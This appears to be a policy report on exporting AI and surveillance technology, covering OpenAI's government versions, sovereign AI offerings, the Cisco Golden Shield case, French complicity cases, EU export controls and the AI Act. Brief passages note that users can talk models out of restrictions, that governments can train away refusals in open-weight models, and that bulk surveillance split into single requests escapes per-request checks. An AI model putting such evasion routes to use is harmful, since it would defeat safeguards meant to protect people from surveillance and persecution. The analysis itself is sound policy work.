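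None of these methods is fully reliable. Semafor notes that users can sometimes talk a model out of its restrictions, and that its answers are somewhat unpredictable. This unpredictability also complicates testing, since one flattering answer about the monarchy proves little. A tester would have to put the same questions to the global and government versions many times and compare the results. Outsiders can test only the global version. OpenAI has released test scenarios for checking its models against its own rules, and it could run them on a government version and publish the scores.

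### Which of OpenAI's promises cover a government version

OpenAI published its policy on local versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day as Semafor's story. It describes a pilot in Estonia, where students use a ChatGPT adapted to the national curriculum. The policy draws on the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. Both documents contain two sets of promises, and the difference between the two sets matters a good deal for a government customer.

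The first set covers every deployment. OpenAI says nobody should use its models for persecution, mass surveillance, or crimes such as torture and genocide. It also rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" and uses that undermine human autonomy or erode civic participation. The company commits to protecting its users' privacy.

The second set covers products OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. In these products, OpenAI may adapt the wording and tone to a country, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it will disclose in the answer what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI will also mark anything added.

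In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models, and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the second set too, "though we do not require it". A tool for Emirati civil servants would most likely be run by one of those two groups. If so, OpenAI has promised that the government version will not help with persecution, but not that it will be objective or tell an official what it left out. This would change if OpenAI offered a localized ChatGPT directly to the Emirati public. Nothing OpenAI has published prevents it from also writing the second set into its contract with G42.

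Even the consumer promise has an exception, because the Model Spec bars localization from overriding the more binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government writes its own laws, so it could use legislation to obtain a restriction that OpenAI would refuse as a customer request, although consumers would at least see a notice.

There are decent reasons for treating workplace tools differently. A health ministry in any country may want its chatbot to explain official policy without debating it, and a company's customer service bot doesn't need to be balanced about competitors. OpenAI also argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It notes that users can always use its consumer products for a transparent version.

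That last point helps a civil servant who doubts an answer and has ChatGPT on a phone, but not the person the answer is about. If a police officer asked a slanted chatbot to summarise a file on an activist, the activist would never see the summary and so could not compare it with another version.

Much then depends on the ban on manipulation, which does cover government versions. A chatbot that steers millions of citizens towards the monarchy's view looks like large-scale manipulation, but one that gives a few thousand officials the government's own position on a border dispute probably does not. The version Semafor described could be either kind, and OpenAI would decide which.

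### Whether OpenAI could detect surveillance

The ban on mass surveillance is the clearest of the limits, but the model can't enforce it alone. An agency with a million intercepted messages could send them to the model one at a time and ask whether each is hostile to the government. A newspaper sorting readers' comments might send almost identical requests. OpenAI says its models can rely only on what they observe in the current interaction and rarely know a user's full situation or what will happen to the answer. Somebody would have to look at requests across the whole account to notice the pattern.

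OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement among its safeguards outside the model. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these would work on a government account. In November Abu Dhabi said that its government project runs on OpenAI's service inside Emirati data centres. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* describes the version for businesses and universities, in which computers in the UAE process the questions and files, while functions such as logins, routing and analytics may still run elsewhere. If the government's arrangement is similar, OpenAI could probably cut off an agency's access, as Microsoft did with an Israeli unit, but it would first have to find out what the agency was doing.

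### Sovereign AI for sale

Many governments want to depend less on foreign AI companies, and those companies now sell them "sovereign AI" products for this purpose. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, surveys the main offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It concludes that these products give buyers more control over data and computers but often change the form of their dependence instead of ending it.

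The cloud products come in three types. In the first, the American company runs the cloud but keeps the data in the buyer's country. Microsoft lets these customers hold the encryption keys, which prevents Microsoft from reading the data. In the second, a local company runs the cloud on American technology, partly to keep foreign authorities from demanding the data. The third is a disconnected system on the buyer's premises, in some cases with no internet connection at all.

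These features protect a hospital's records from a foreign court, but they also remove a vendor's means of noticing that a customer is spying on its own citizens. Governments adopt the disconnected type mostly for national security, defence and critical infrastructure, so vendors can see the least of the work most likely to involve surveillance. However, Meinhardt and colleagues question how disconnected some of these systems are and ask whether an American company could still shut them down.

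OpenAI sells access to its models, and buyers can neither inspect nor modify the underlying systems. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries programme by June 2026, six of them purely educational. When OpenAI (2025) launched the programme, it promised to spread "democratic AI", which it said included preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". The first partner was the UAE, which the American organisation Freedom House rates as "not free". OpenAI argues that working with non-democratic governments can make them more liberal. That is possible, but the company would need to show some sign of it, such as a government accepting a limit it had previously refused.

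### Open-weight models

Nvidia, the American chip company, offers governments something closer to ownership. Besides chips and data centres, it supplies open-weight models, which anyone can download, and software to train them further on local data. By June 2026 it had led or supported specialised AI data centres, which it calls AI factories, in 25 countries. A telecommunications company in Ecuador uses one for purposes that include "urban safety", which could cover police cameras or flood warnings.

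A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use all three of the methods described earlier without asking anyone. It can fine-tune the model on speeches by its ruler, and it can try to train away the model's refusals. The developer can attach a licence with rules against surveillance, but it can't see whether the customer obeys them and can't take the model back. The developer's only real influence comes before release, when it decides what to teach the model and whether to publish it.

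Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open-source AI as a way for countries to keep their options open. That is good advice for a country worried that Washington could cut off its access, but it is less reassuring for people whose own government is the threat. Citizens can download the same models, though. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because small models can run on a phone and dissidents could share versions that generate text questioning their rulers. Private copies would give citizens other answers but would not change the tools police use.

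OpenAI's bargaining power also depends on how much better its models are than open-weight ones. The UAE has spent years trying to develop its own models that are good at Arabic and reflect its culture. If OpenAI refused to allow a political slant, the government could train that slant into an open-weight model and accept somewhat weaker performance.

### The American AI Exports Program

The United States government also wants these sales. In 2025 an executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which promotes "full-stack" packages that include everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. Companies apply as a group and name the countries they want to sell to, and the commerce secretary decides which packages become officially supported exports. The International Trade Administration (2026), part of the Commerce Department, reported in July that it had received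 78 applications. On 17 November OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile and said the partnership has support from the Commerce Department's "American SI Exports Program", which is probably the same programme under a new name.

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) requires proposals to comply with American export controls and "end user policies". The law firm Pillsbury lists the end use and the end user among the national security risks that officials will consider. Yet a government that used a chatbot to sort its journalists into friendly and hostile might pose no danger to the United States. Such a buyer could fail the review for other reasons, but a test of American security does not directly assess what a system does to people in the importing country.

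The selection rules may even strengthen the buyer's bargaining position. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* says an application has a better case if it targets a market where American involvement could sway a choice between American technology and that of a rival such as China. When OpenAI for Countries began, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* identified how much customization OpenAI would allow as an important factor for countries weighing American against Chinese systems. A government that can credibly threaten to buy a Chinese system is therefore well placed to ask for a chatbot that reflects its politics, and both OpenAI and Washington would have a reason to agree.

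## The lawsuit against Cisco over China's Golden Shield

In 2011, a group of Falun Gong practitioners sued Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, in California. Falun Gong is a religious movement that the Chinese state banned in 1999. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had helped design the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese police used to find practitioners, whom officials then detained and tortured.

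The plaintiffs lost in the U.S. Supreme Court on 23 June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. No court ever tried their allegations. The justices decided only whether two American statutes allow victims to sue those who help a torturer.

### What the plaintiffs alleged

The most detailed summary of the complaint is in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The plaintiffs were thirteen Chinese nationals and one US citizen, Charles Lee. According to the complaint, the Communist Party wanted to track Falun Gong's internet use nationwide, but Chinese companies could not yet build such a system. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, began meeting China's president in 1998 to discuss the project. At trade shows in Beijing, Cisco handed out brochures presenting its services as useful for the *douzheng* of Falun Gong,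 the Party's term for a campaign of persecution, which the plaintiffs translate as "violent struggle". The police chose Cisco in 2001 to submit a design, and it later won several contracts.

The most specific claim is that Cisco's technology identified Falun Gong practitioners using a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity typical of the religion's followers. Geedge's engineers, by contrast, use signatures to recognise apps. Cisco allegedly added new signatures in regular software upgrades and trained police and agents of Office 610, the Party body in charge of persecuting Falun Gong. It is also said to have supplied a tool that could detect Falun Gong emails, and to have helped connect databases holding practitioners' addresses, family details and interrogation records. The project later included a national video network, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor's Supreme Court dissent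 describes as working with face recognition.

All the plaintiffs said the Golden Shield had identified them. Several said interrogators also used its data to make them renounce their beliefs. Wang Weiyu, for example, alleged that officials who had isolated and tortured him used information from the system to threaten his wife. Two plaintiffs sued on behalf of relatives, one who died of a beating in detention and one who disappeared.

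If all this is true, Cisco built the target into the product, as Hikvision did with its Uyghur filter, rather than leaving the police to choose the targets.

### Cisco's defence

Cisco denies customising its products for repression. It also argued in court that police could have used its tools lawfully, so it had not substantially assisted any crime. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting the company, says that Cisco sold networking hardware and software to Chinese law enforcement agencies as US Commerce Department regulations permitted. The foundation is wrong to say that the Ninth Circuit ordered Cisco to stand trial. The appeals court only allowed the case to continue, and Cisco could still have contested every factual claim.

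Cisco had asked the courts to dismiss the case at the outset. Judges ruling on such a request must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and ask whether the law would then offer a remedy. The accounts in the judgments are therefore the plaintiffs' version, which nobody has tested by questioning witnesses or examining Cisco's files in court.

Some outside evidence makes that version's claims about marketing more credible. American University Business Law Review (2025) cites an Associated Press investigation, based on internal documents, which reported that Cisco saw the Golden Shield as "a sales opportunity" and had prepared a sales presentation. This evidence does not establish what Cisco's engineers built or whether they knew about torture.

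### Selling a product and knowingly helping

Trial judge Edward Davila dismissed the case in 2014. He found it plausible that Cisco had custom-designed software that police used to track Falun Gong believers, but he doubted that the company could be sued in the United States over abuses in China, according to Bloomberg (2023). He also held that the complaint did not show that Cisco knew it was contributing to violations of international law. The appeal took years, partly because the judges waited for Supreme Court rulings in similar cases.

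In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived the claims against Cisco. It held that a company aids and abets a violation of international law if its help has a substantial effect on the crime and the company knows that its help will contribute or is substantially likely to. The company does not have to want the crime to happen.

In two trials after the Second World War, the verdicts depended on what the sellers of poison gas knew. A British tribunal convicted the owner of a chemical company and his deputy of selling the gas to the SS. The gas was also a delousing agent and legal to sell, but the two men knew that the SS would use it to kill people. In a separate trial, judges acquitted industrialists who had sold poison gas to German security forces, because the evidence did not show that they knew how it would be used.

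The judges used the same reasoning to answer Cisco's argument about lawful uses. They accepted that Chinese police also used the Golden Shield for some legitimate work, but asked what effect Cisco's help had in practice. They cited a tribunal that convicted Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, partly for giving rebels in Sierra Leone satellite phones and other communications equipment that helped them coordinate attacks. They added that Cisco's help mattered more because China could not have built an equivalent system itself at the time.

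As evidence of what Cisco knew, the plaintiffs pointed to a company presentation that listed *douzheng* among the project's key purposes. Shareholders had proposed resolutions about human rights abuses in seven different years between 2002 and 2010, and the US State Department had reported on the torture of Falun Gong practitioners every year since 1999.

Selling a standard router to a foreign police force would not normally meet this test. Niagara Networks, which told Amnesty International that it did not know who used its equipment in Pakistan, would have a much stronger defence than a company that trained the officers. A knowledge test could encourage vendors not to ask questions, but the Ninth Circuit limited that incentive by holding that judges may treat a company as knowing about widely known abuses.

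Two other federal appeals courts had set a stricter test, requiring that a company act with the purpose of bringing about the abuse. That would protect a vendor that knew about the torture but cared only about the contract. The Ninth Circuit thought the claims against Cisco would probably pass this test too, because the company had allegedly won its contracts by tailoring its help to the persecution.

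The plaintiffs also had to show that their claims had a strong connection to the United States, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2013 that the main statute does not cover conduct abroad. They alleged that engineers in San Jose had designed and maintained the system and that Cisco had made some of its components in the United States. The Ninth Circuit found these allegations sufficient for the claims against Cisco, but found too little conduct in the United States by the two executives also sued.

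### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim over a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations", but does not specify which wrongs. In 2004 the Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* that the statute creates no right to sue, but that judges could cautiously recognise one for violations of clear and widely accepted international rules. They also had to consider whether this was wise, given the risks to foreign policy.

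Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, ended that possibility for two reasons. First, suits about violations of international law nearly always involve foreign policy, since even a case against an American company usually requires a court to examine what a foreign government did. Second, only Congress should create new rights to sue. Under the Court's recent decisions, judges may not create such a right if there is a single sound reason to think that Congress might not want the suit. Barrett held that there is always at least one such reason in cases under this statute, so the class of cases in which judges could safely act "is a null set".

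The majority's ruling did not affect claims over three wrongs that lawyers recognised in 1789: piracy, violating a promise of safe passage and infringing the rights of ambassadors. Because judges could not create a right to sue over torture or arbitrary detention under this statute, they could not create one for helping to commit those crimes either.

The Court could have ruled for Cisco more narrowly, by applying the *Sosa* test to this case alone, as White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* notes. At the April hearing, several justices suggested that such claims should depend on the facts of each case, according to Law360's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Doe I, et al*. The broader ruling also prevents foreigners from using the 1789 statute against people who commit abuses themselves.

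Lee, the American plaintiff, relied on the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The act allows suits only against individuals, so he sued Chambers and Fredy Cheung, a vice president of Cisco's Chinese subsidiary. Under the act, a person who "subjects" someone to torture is liable. Barrett read "subjects" as requiring a causal connection between torturer and victim, whereas people can aid a crime from several steps away. She also reasoned that Congress knows how to write liability for aiding into a statute and had not done so in this one.

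The reported 6–3 vote applies only to the older statute. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with the majority's result on the 1991 act, though Jackson objected to any suggestion that Congress must use the exact words "aid" and "abet".

| | Alien Tort Statute (1789) | Torture Victim Protection Act (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Chinese nationals | Charles Lee, a US citizen |
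| Whom they sued | Cisco and two executives | The two executives |
| Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Claims against Cisco may proceed | Claim may proceed |
| Supreme Court, 2026 | Claims fail, 6–3 | Claim fails, 8–1 |
| Who can still face a suit | Those responsible for the three wrongs recognised in 1789 | Individuals who torture or order torture |

### Sotomayor's dissent

Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She cited legal opinions from the 1790s in which Thomas Jefferson and two attorneys general thought foreigners could use the statute against Americans who had abducted slaves from Spanish and French territory or helped plunder a British colony. None of those cases fits the three wrongs for which the majority still allowed suits. Barrett answered that judges of that period believed they were discovering existing law, so the early examples do not establish a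 power to create new rights. That may be right, but it does not fully explain why suits for exactly three wrongs should survive.

On foreign policy, Sotomayor noted that Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and that China had filed an objection in an earlier case but not in this one. She doubted that a private suit against an American company would do much further damage. Her argument is fairly persuasive about Cisco, but a court judgment differs from a political statement. Judge Morgan Christen had argued in her partial dissent at the Ninth Circuit that the plaintiffs could not win unless an American court found that China's Party and police ministry had violated international law. A president can choose whether and when to condemn another government, but does not control the timing of a trial. The US government supported Cisco in the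 Supreme Court.

Sotomayor also disputed that such suits had become excessive. By 2022, plaintiffs had filed only about 300 suits under the statute, and 52 had succeeded. The majority pointed out that many others had ended in large settlements. White & Case expects such settlements to become less common.

She was the only justice who would have let Lee's claim proceed. She argued that, in ordinary English, a company that equips a torture chamber subjects the victim to torture, as does an informant who tells the torturer about the victim's weaknesses. The informant example resembles what the plaintiffs said the Golden Shield's databases did.

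### State law and Congress

The ruling determines who can sue under two American statutes. It does not decide whether Cisco did what the plaintiffs alleged, or whether such help is lawful under international law or morally acceptable. Cisco did not dispute before the justices that international law recognises liability for aiding torture. Barrett wrote that "the political branches or other international actors may well provide redress".

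Victims could in principle sue under state law, without relying on the two federal statutes, for ordinary wrongs such as battery or wrongful death. The original complaint included state claims, though the appeal did not concern them. Plaintiffs would still have to persuade a court to judge events in China under American or Chinese law, and much of the alleged conduct is so old that time limits could defeat a new suit.

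Congress could let people sue those who help with torture by adding a few words to the 1991 act. To reach Cisco itself, it would also have to extend the act to companies, and a new law might not cover sales from the early 2000s. The subject has drawn some interest in Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Doe I, et al* (2025), lists a brief from four members of the House, including the Republican Christopher Smith and the Democrat Stephen Lynch. Congress can also act before a sale through export licensing, but if Washington Legal Foundation is right, the existing rules allowed Cisco's sales.

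### The French case against Amesys and Nexa

France has taken a different approach, treating the sale of surveillance technology as possible criminal complicity in torture. In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with technology to intercept and analyse communications. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, and the French organisation LDH filed a criminal complaint in October 2011, the same year as the Cisco suit. Paris prosecutors saw insufficient grounds for an investigation, but an investigating judge opened one anyway in 2012. Six Libyan victims later joined the case.

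Investigating judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees in 2021. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against the company and the executives but dismissed those against the employees. The judges have since appointed a technical expert, and in April 2025 the case was still under investigation, according to TRIAL International's chronology *Amesys and two of its executives*, last updated that month. The charges may not lead to a trial, because the investigating judges must first finish their work and then decide whether to send the defendants to court, as FIDH explained after the first charges.

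A second complaint, filed in 2017, concerns a 2014 sale to Egypt by Nexa Technologies, the successor to Amesys. It followed a report in the French magazine *Télérama* that Amesys had changed its name and shareholders to sell to President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi's government. In June 2021 judges charged three current and former Nexa executives with complicity in torture and forced disappearances, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*. They charged the company later that year, and its lawyer declined to comment. The 2022 appeal ruling on Amesys concerned Libya, so it does not settle whether the Egyptian charges still stand. The judges also extended their inquiry to sales to Saudi Arabia, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

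The French investigators have records from the buyer, which the Falun Gong plaintiffs never had. Dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged in 2016, after his government fell, and reportedly show that it used Amesys's technology to track, arrest and torture opponents. A company's own files may reveal what it sold and what it knew, but the buyer usually holds the records of how the technology was used. In China, the Party that allegedly ordered the torture still controls those records.

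## Export controls and European Union rules on modified AI systems

Lawsuits like *Cisco v. Doe* begin after the harm. A government can also require a licence before a sale, or impose duties on the seller that last as long as the product is in use. The European Union (EU) has laws of both kinds, and a hypothetical sale can show how they work together.

Suppose an EU company sells face recognition software to police in a country outside the EU. Under the contract, the police will use it to search recorded camera footage for people wanted for serious crimes. Two years later, after large protests, the police start using the software to identify people who marched. They also pay a local contractor to retrain it on partly covered faces.

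### Whether the sale needs a licence

The main law that applies before the sale is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Companies need a licence to export anything on its control list, which includes equipment for intercepting phone calls and tools for delivering spyware. Face recognition is not on the list, so the company in the example would need a licence only under Article 5, a "catch-all" rule for unlisted cyber-surveillance items.

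The regulation defines these as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" using data from information and telecommunication systems. Almost every word of this matters to a face recognition company, and the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) set out how exporters should read it:

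| Part of the definition | Meaning in the guidelines | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Specially designed | Covert surveillance was the main purpose of the design, though other uses are possible | Doubtful, if the company designed the software to identify people for many purposes |
| Covert | People cannot objectively expect the surveillance | Possible even with visible cameras, if police use the footage for a purpose people were not told about |
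| Data from information systems | Includes analysis of stored camera images, but not filming people in public | Met, because the software searches recordings |

Under the guidelines, face recognition does not automatically meet the definition, but software that can analyse stored video could. Cameras alone do not meet it, although a system combining cameras and AI might. One company could therefore need a licence for the software while another needs none for the cameras that supply the video.

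The phrase "specially designed" is the weakest part of the rule because it depends on why a company built its product, and the company is the best source on that. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) gives the example of MSAB, a Swedish company that sells tools for copying data from locked phones. Sweden's export authority said that such tools may fall outside the controls because MSAB did not specially design them for covert surveillance. This makes some sense, since people usually know when police have taken their phone, but the same reasoning would exempt much face recognition software.

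### What the company has to know

If the software does meet the definition, Article 5 requires the company to get a licence when the national licensing authority tells it that the software is or may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the company itself becomes aware of such an intention, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

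The company has to report only misuse it knows about, although the authority can act on possible misuse. Under the guidelines, being aware means having "positive knowledge of the intended misuse", and a theoretical risk is not enough. The guidelines also expect the company to have taken steps to find out, so it can't protect itself by asking no questions. Germany's export authority writes that "passivity does not protect" in a leaflet quoted by Human Rights Watch.

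The guidelines' red flags include marketing that mentions covert surveillance, signs that the goods could help customise or configure a system already known for abuse, and a buyer with an obvious relationship to a government that has a record of repression. The last would apply to every police force in a repressive state.

In the example, the company would probably see that last red flag if the country had a history of jailing protesters. But the contract mentions only wanted criminals, and a red flag is not positive knowledge. A careful company would contact the authority anyway, but a less careful one could plausibly decide it had nothing to report. Human Rights Watch points out that reporting is against the company's commercial interest.

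The protests come two years too late to affect this decision, but they could affect the next one, because the regulation covers software sent electronically and an update may count as a new export. By then the company might know from the news what the police were doing. If the police still wanted updates, the licensing authority would have another chance to decide whether to allow the export.

### What the licensing figures show

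EU countries received 320 applications in 2024 to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They issued 293 licences and refused 13, so about 4 per cent of decisions were refusals. In 2023 they issued 330 and refused 20.

Interception equipment accounted for 233 of the applications, software for monitoring communications for 46 and tools related to spyware for 18. The remaining 23 would include any for face recognition software. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, notes that there were no applications for forensic tools. Either European companies sell very little of this technology abroad or, more likely, they sell much of it without a licence.

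A low refusal rate could mean that authorities approve nearly anything, or that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. The published figures don't show which explanation is right because they list the types of technology and the destinations separately. Readers can see that someone applied to export interception equipment and that someone applied to export to a particular country, but not whether it was the same application. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies sell these products that combining the lists might identify the companies.

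Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU countries for their own data, and seven supplied it. According to their answers, Bulgaria licensed exports of spyware-related tools, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, and Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. The governments of Azerbaijan and Rwanda both have records of spying on journalists and critics. Poland's ministry said several agencies had examined the Rwandan sale and found no risk of human rights violations. The data do not show what either government did with the equipment, but these were listed products that officials had to review. Since Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda, the company in the example would have a good chance of getting a licence for face recognition.

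### The AI Act and exported systems

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties after a sale. It places most of them on the provider, the company or authority that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A police force that uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties.

The EU AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It can also apply to a system abroad if someone uses its output in the EU. It does not apply to a foreign police force that searches its own footage for its own purposes, or to the European company's sale of the system to that force.

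Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited, with some exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places and software that infers people's race or political opinions from their faces. But AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, notes that the bans cover only systems sold or used in the EU, so companies can still export banned ones. The Act would not stop a European company from building an ethnicity filter like Hikvision's for a foreign police force, though the dual-use regulation might.

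During the negotiations, Mher Hakobyan objected in Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* that lawmakers were ready to let companies export the technologies they were trying to ban at home. An export ban would be simple to apply to an ethnicity filter, which officials could find in the product before export. It would be harder to apply to live face recognition, because European police may use it in some cases, such as searching for a kidnapped child, and the same software performs both permitted and forbidden searches.

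### Who answers for a modified system

The AI Act's rules on modified systems would apply if the police force in the example were inside the EU. Under Article 25, a user or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

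Software that identifies people from camera footage is generally high-risk already, so the question is whether the police have substantially modified it. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the rules or alters the purpose it was assessed for. Retraining the software on covered faces would probably qualify. Using it to search for protesters instead of murderers might not, because the software stays the same, even though this change matters far more to the people in the footage. The Commission is supposed to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify this.

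If the retraining does count, the police or their contractor take over the provider's duties, and the original company is no longer the provider of that system. An amendment passed in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still requires the company to hand over technical documents, disclose known failures and give the new provider access for testing. It can be fined if it refuses. A company can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but that would hardly work for a product that was already high-risk when it was sold.

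Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it is in use. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72*, the provider must collect data on how the system performs in practice and use them to manage its risks. However, the article exempts sensitive operational data held by police. A provider might therefore learn that its software makes more mistakes on blurred images without learning whom the police were looking for. Once the police become the provider, they also take over the monitoring.

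Few of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For law enforcement AI, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review (2026). The amendment did not postpone Article 72, but that article's duty to monitor high-risk systems has little effect until the rules that classify them apply.

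| | Police outside the EU | Police inside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Needed if Article 5 of the dual-use regulation applies and the authority requires one | Not needed for this software |
| Banned practices | AI Act does not apply | Banned since 2 February 2025 |
| Monitoring by the provider | Only if the contract requires it | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
| Responsibility after a substantial modification | Depends on the contract and local law | Passes to whoever made the change, from 2 December 2027 |
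| Systems already in use by then | AI Act does not apply | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

A company could offer foreign customers the same documents and monitoring that it must provide in Europe, and a buyer could ask for them in the contract, but a government that wants to identify protesters has no reason to do so.

### The due diligence directive

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to identify and prevent harm to human rights, including harm caused by business partners if it relates to the company's "chain of activities", as Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) describes. The chain covers suppliers and only some of what happens after production, according to DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*. It can include distributing a product for the company, but not a customer's use of the product. According to Human Rights Watch,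 the directive applies to dual-use goods only until the export licensing process.

In February 2026 the EU also narrowed the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026) reports that EU countries have until 26 July 2028 to write the changes into national law. Most specialist face recognition companies are much smaller than the new thresholds. Even a very large company would not have to check, under this directive, what the police did with its software two years after the sale.

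### The American listing of Sandvine

American controls on surveillance exports are narrower than Europe's in one respect. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* notes that the United States controls only specific products agreed with other countries and has no equivalent of the EU's catch-all. But the United States can also put a whole company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, as it did with the Canadian company Sandvine in February 2024.

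The United States put Sandvine on a trade restriction list because Egypt's government had used its products to censor news and human rights activists, according to Law360. Sandvine could then not receive American goods or technology without a special licence, which the US government would probably refuse, as CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms* explains. Officials cut off the company's supplies until it changed its business, and they did not have to examine each sale or prove what Sandvine knew about it.

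By 21 October 2024, when the US government removed Sandvine from the Entity List, the company had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving another 24, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). It had also replaced much of its leadership and set up an ethics committee to review business decisions. Sandvine (2024) said it would sell only in democratic countries in future. A US official called the case "a clear example" of how the list can shape corporate behaviour.

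In *Proceed with caution* (2024), the digital rights group Access Now agreed that the sanctions had worked on the company but warned against removing vendors from the list too early. When the government lifted the sanctions, the company had not finished 24 of its 56 departures. A promise to sell only to democracies would still allow a sale like the one in Buenos Aires.

The threat worked because Sandvine needed American technology and Western customers. Hikvision and Dahua have been on the same list since 2019 and still sell cameras worldwide. A listing hurts them less because they have a huge home market and a government that supports their exports. This kind of pressure therefore works best against vendors from the United States and its allies, which is what the industry complains about.

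### Whether controls only shift sales

Companies that sell surveillance technology argue that if they refuse a customer, a competitor will accept, so export controls eliminate jobs in Europe without protecting anyone. The EU takes this concern seriously. Under its 2021 regulation, guidance for exporters should not impair their "global competitiveness". When the Commission opened a public consultation on the regulation in July 2026, it said it wanted to address new security threats and reduce the burden on businesses, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026).

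The best evidence for the objection is Pakistan, where Geedge replaced Sandvine. But Sandvine left before the United States listed it, so the case shows what can happen when a vendor withdraws, not what the listing caused. It is unclear who, if anyone, replaced Sandvine in most of the other countries it left.

International rules also leave room for competitors. Human Rights Watch notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, the agreement behind most of the EU's control list, has only 42 member governments and is not legally binding. China is not a member. A refusal by Cisco might have delayed the Golden Shield by years, but today a government that wants cameras and face recognition can choose among several Chinese packages.

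European controls, however, are too light to have affected much of the market. Thirteen refusals in a year can't explain China's lead in surveillance AI, even if some companies never applied. The trade data also gave little evidence that Western companies had left autocracies to China. Nor do all companies object to controls. In 2020 IBM called for export restrictions on the kind of face recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Informal agreement on restricting exports of biometric surveillance technology reached by EU*. IBM had given up general-purpose face recognition that year, so the restrictions would have had little effect on its business.

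The objection is probably right about ordinary cameras and basic face matching, which many companies sell, but it is weaker for products with few good suppliers. Human Rights Watch describes MSAB as Europe's main competitor to Cellebrite in phone extraction. If both refused to supply a police force, it might have to accept a worse tool or wait for a replacement. If the replacement took a year to arrive, the police would be unable to open protesters' phones during that year.

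Researchers could test the objection by checking which of the 56 countries on Sandvine's exit list bought a replacement, how long it took and whether it blocked as much. For European exports, they would first need to know which sales governments had refused. Human Rights Watch wants every application published with the exporter, buyer, destination, value, outcome and reasons for the decision. Companies that believe they are losing sales to China would have some reason to support publication, because the records could prove them right.

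## Arguments over whose values should count and what developers owe

An export licence can make a sale lawful, but it doesn't settle whose aims the system should serve. The main candidates are the aims of the developer, the importing government, or the people who will live with the system, and an international minimum standard such as human rights law.

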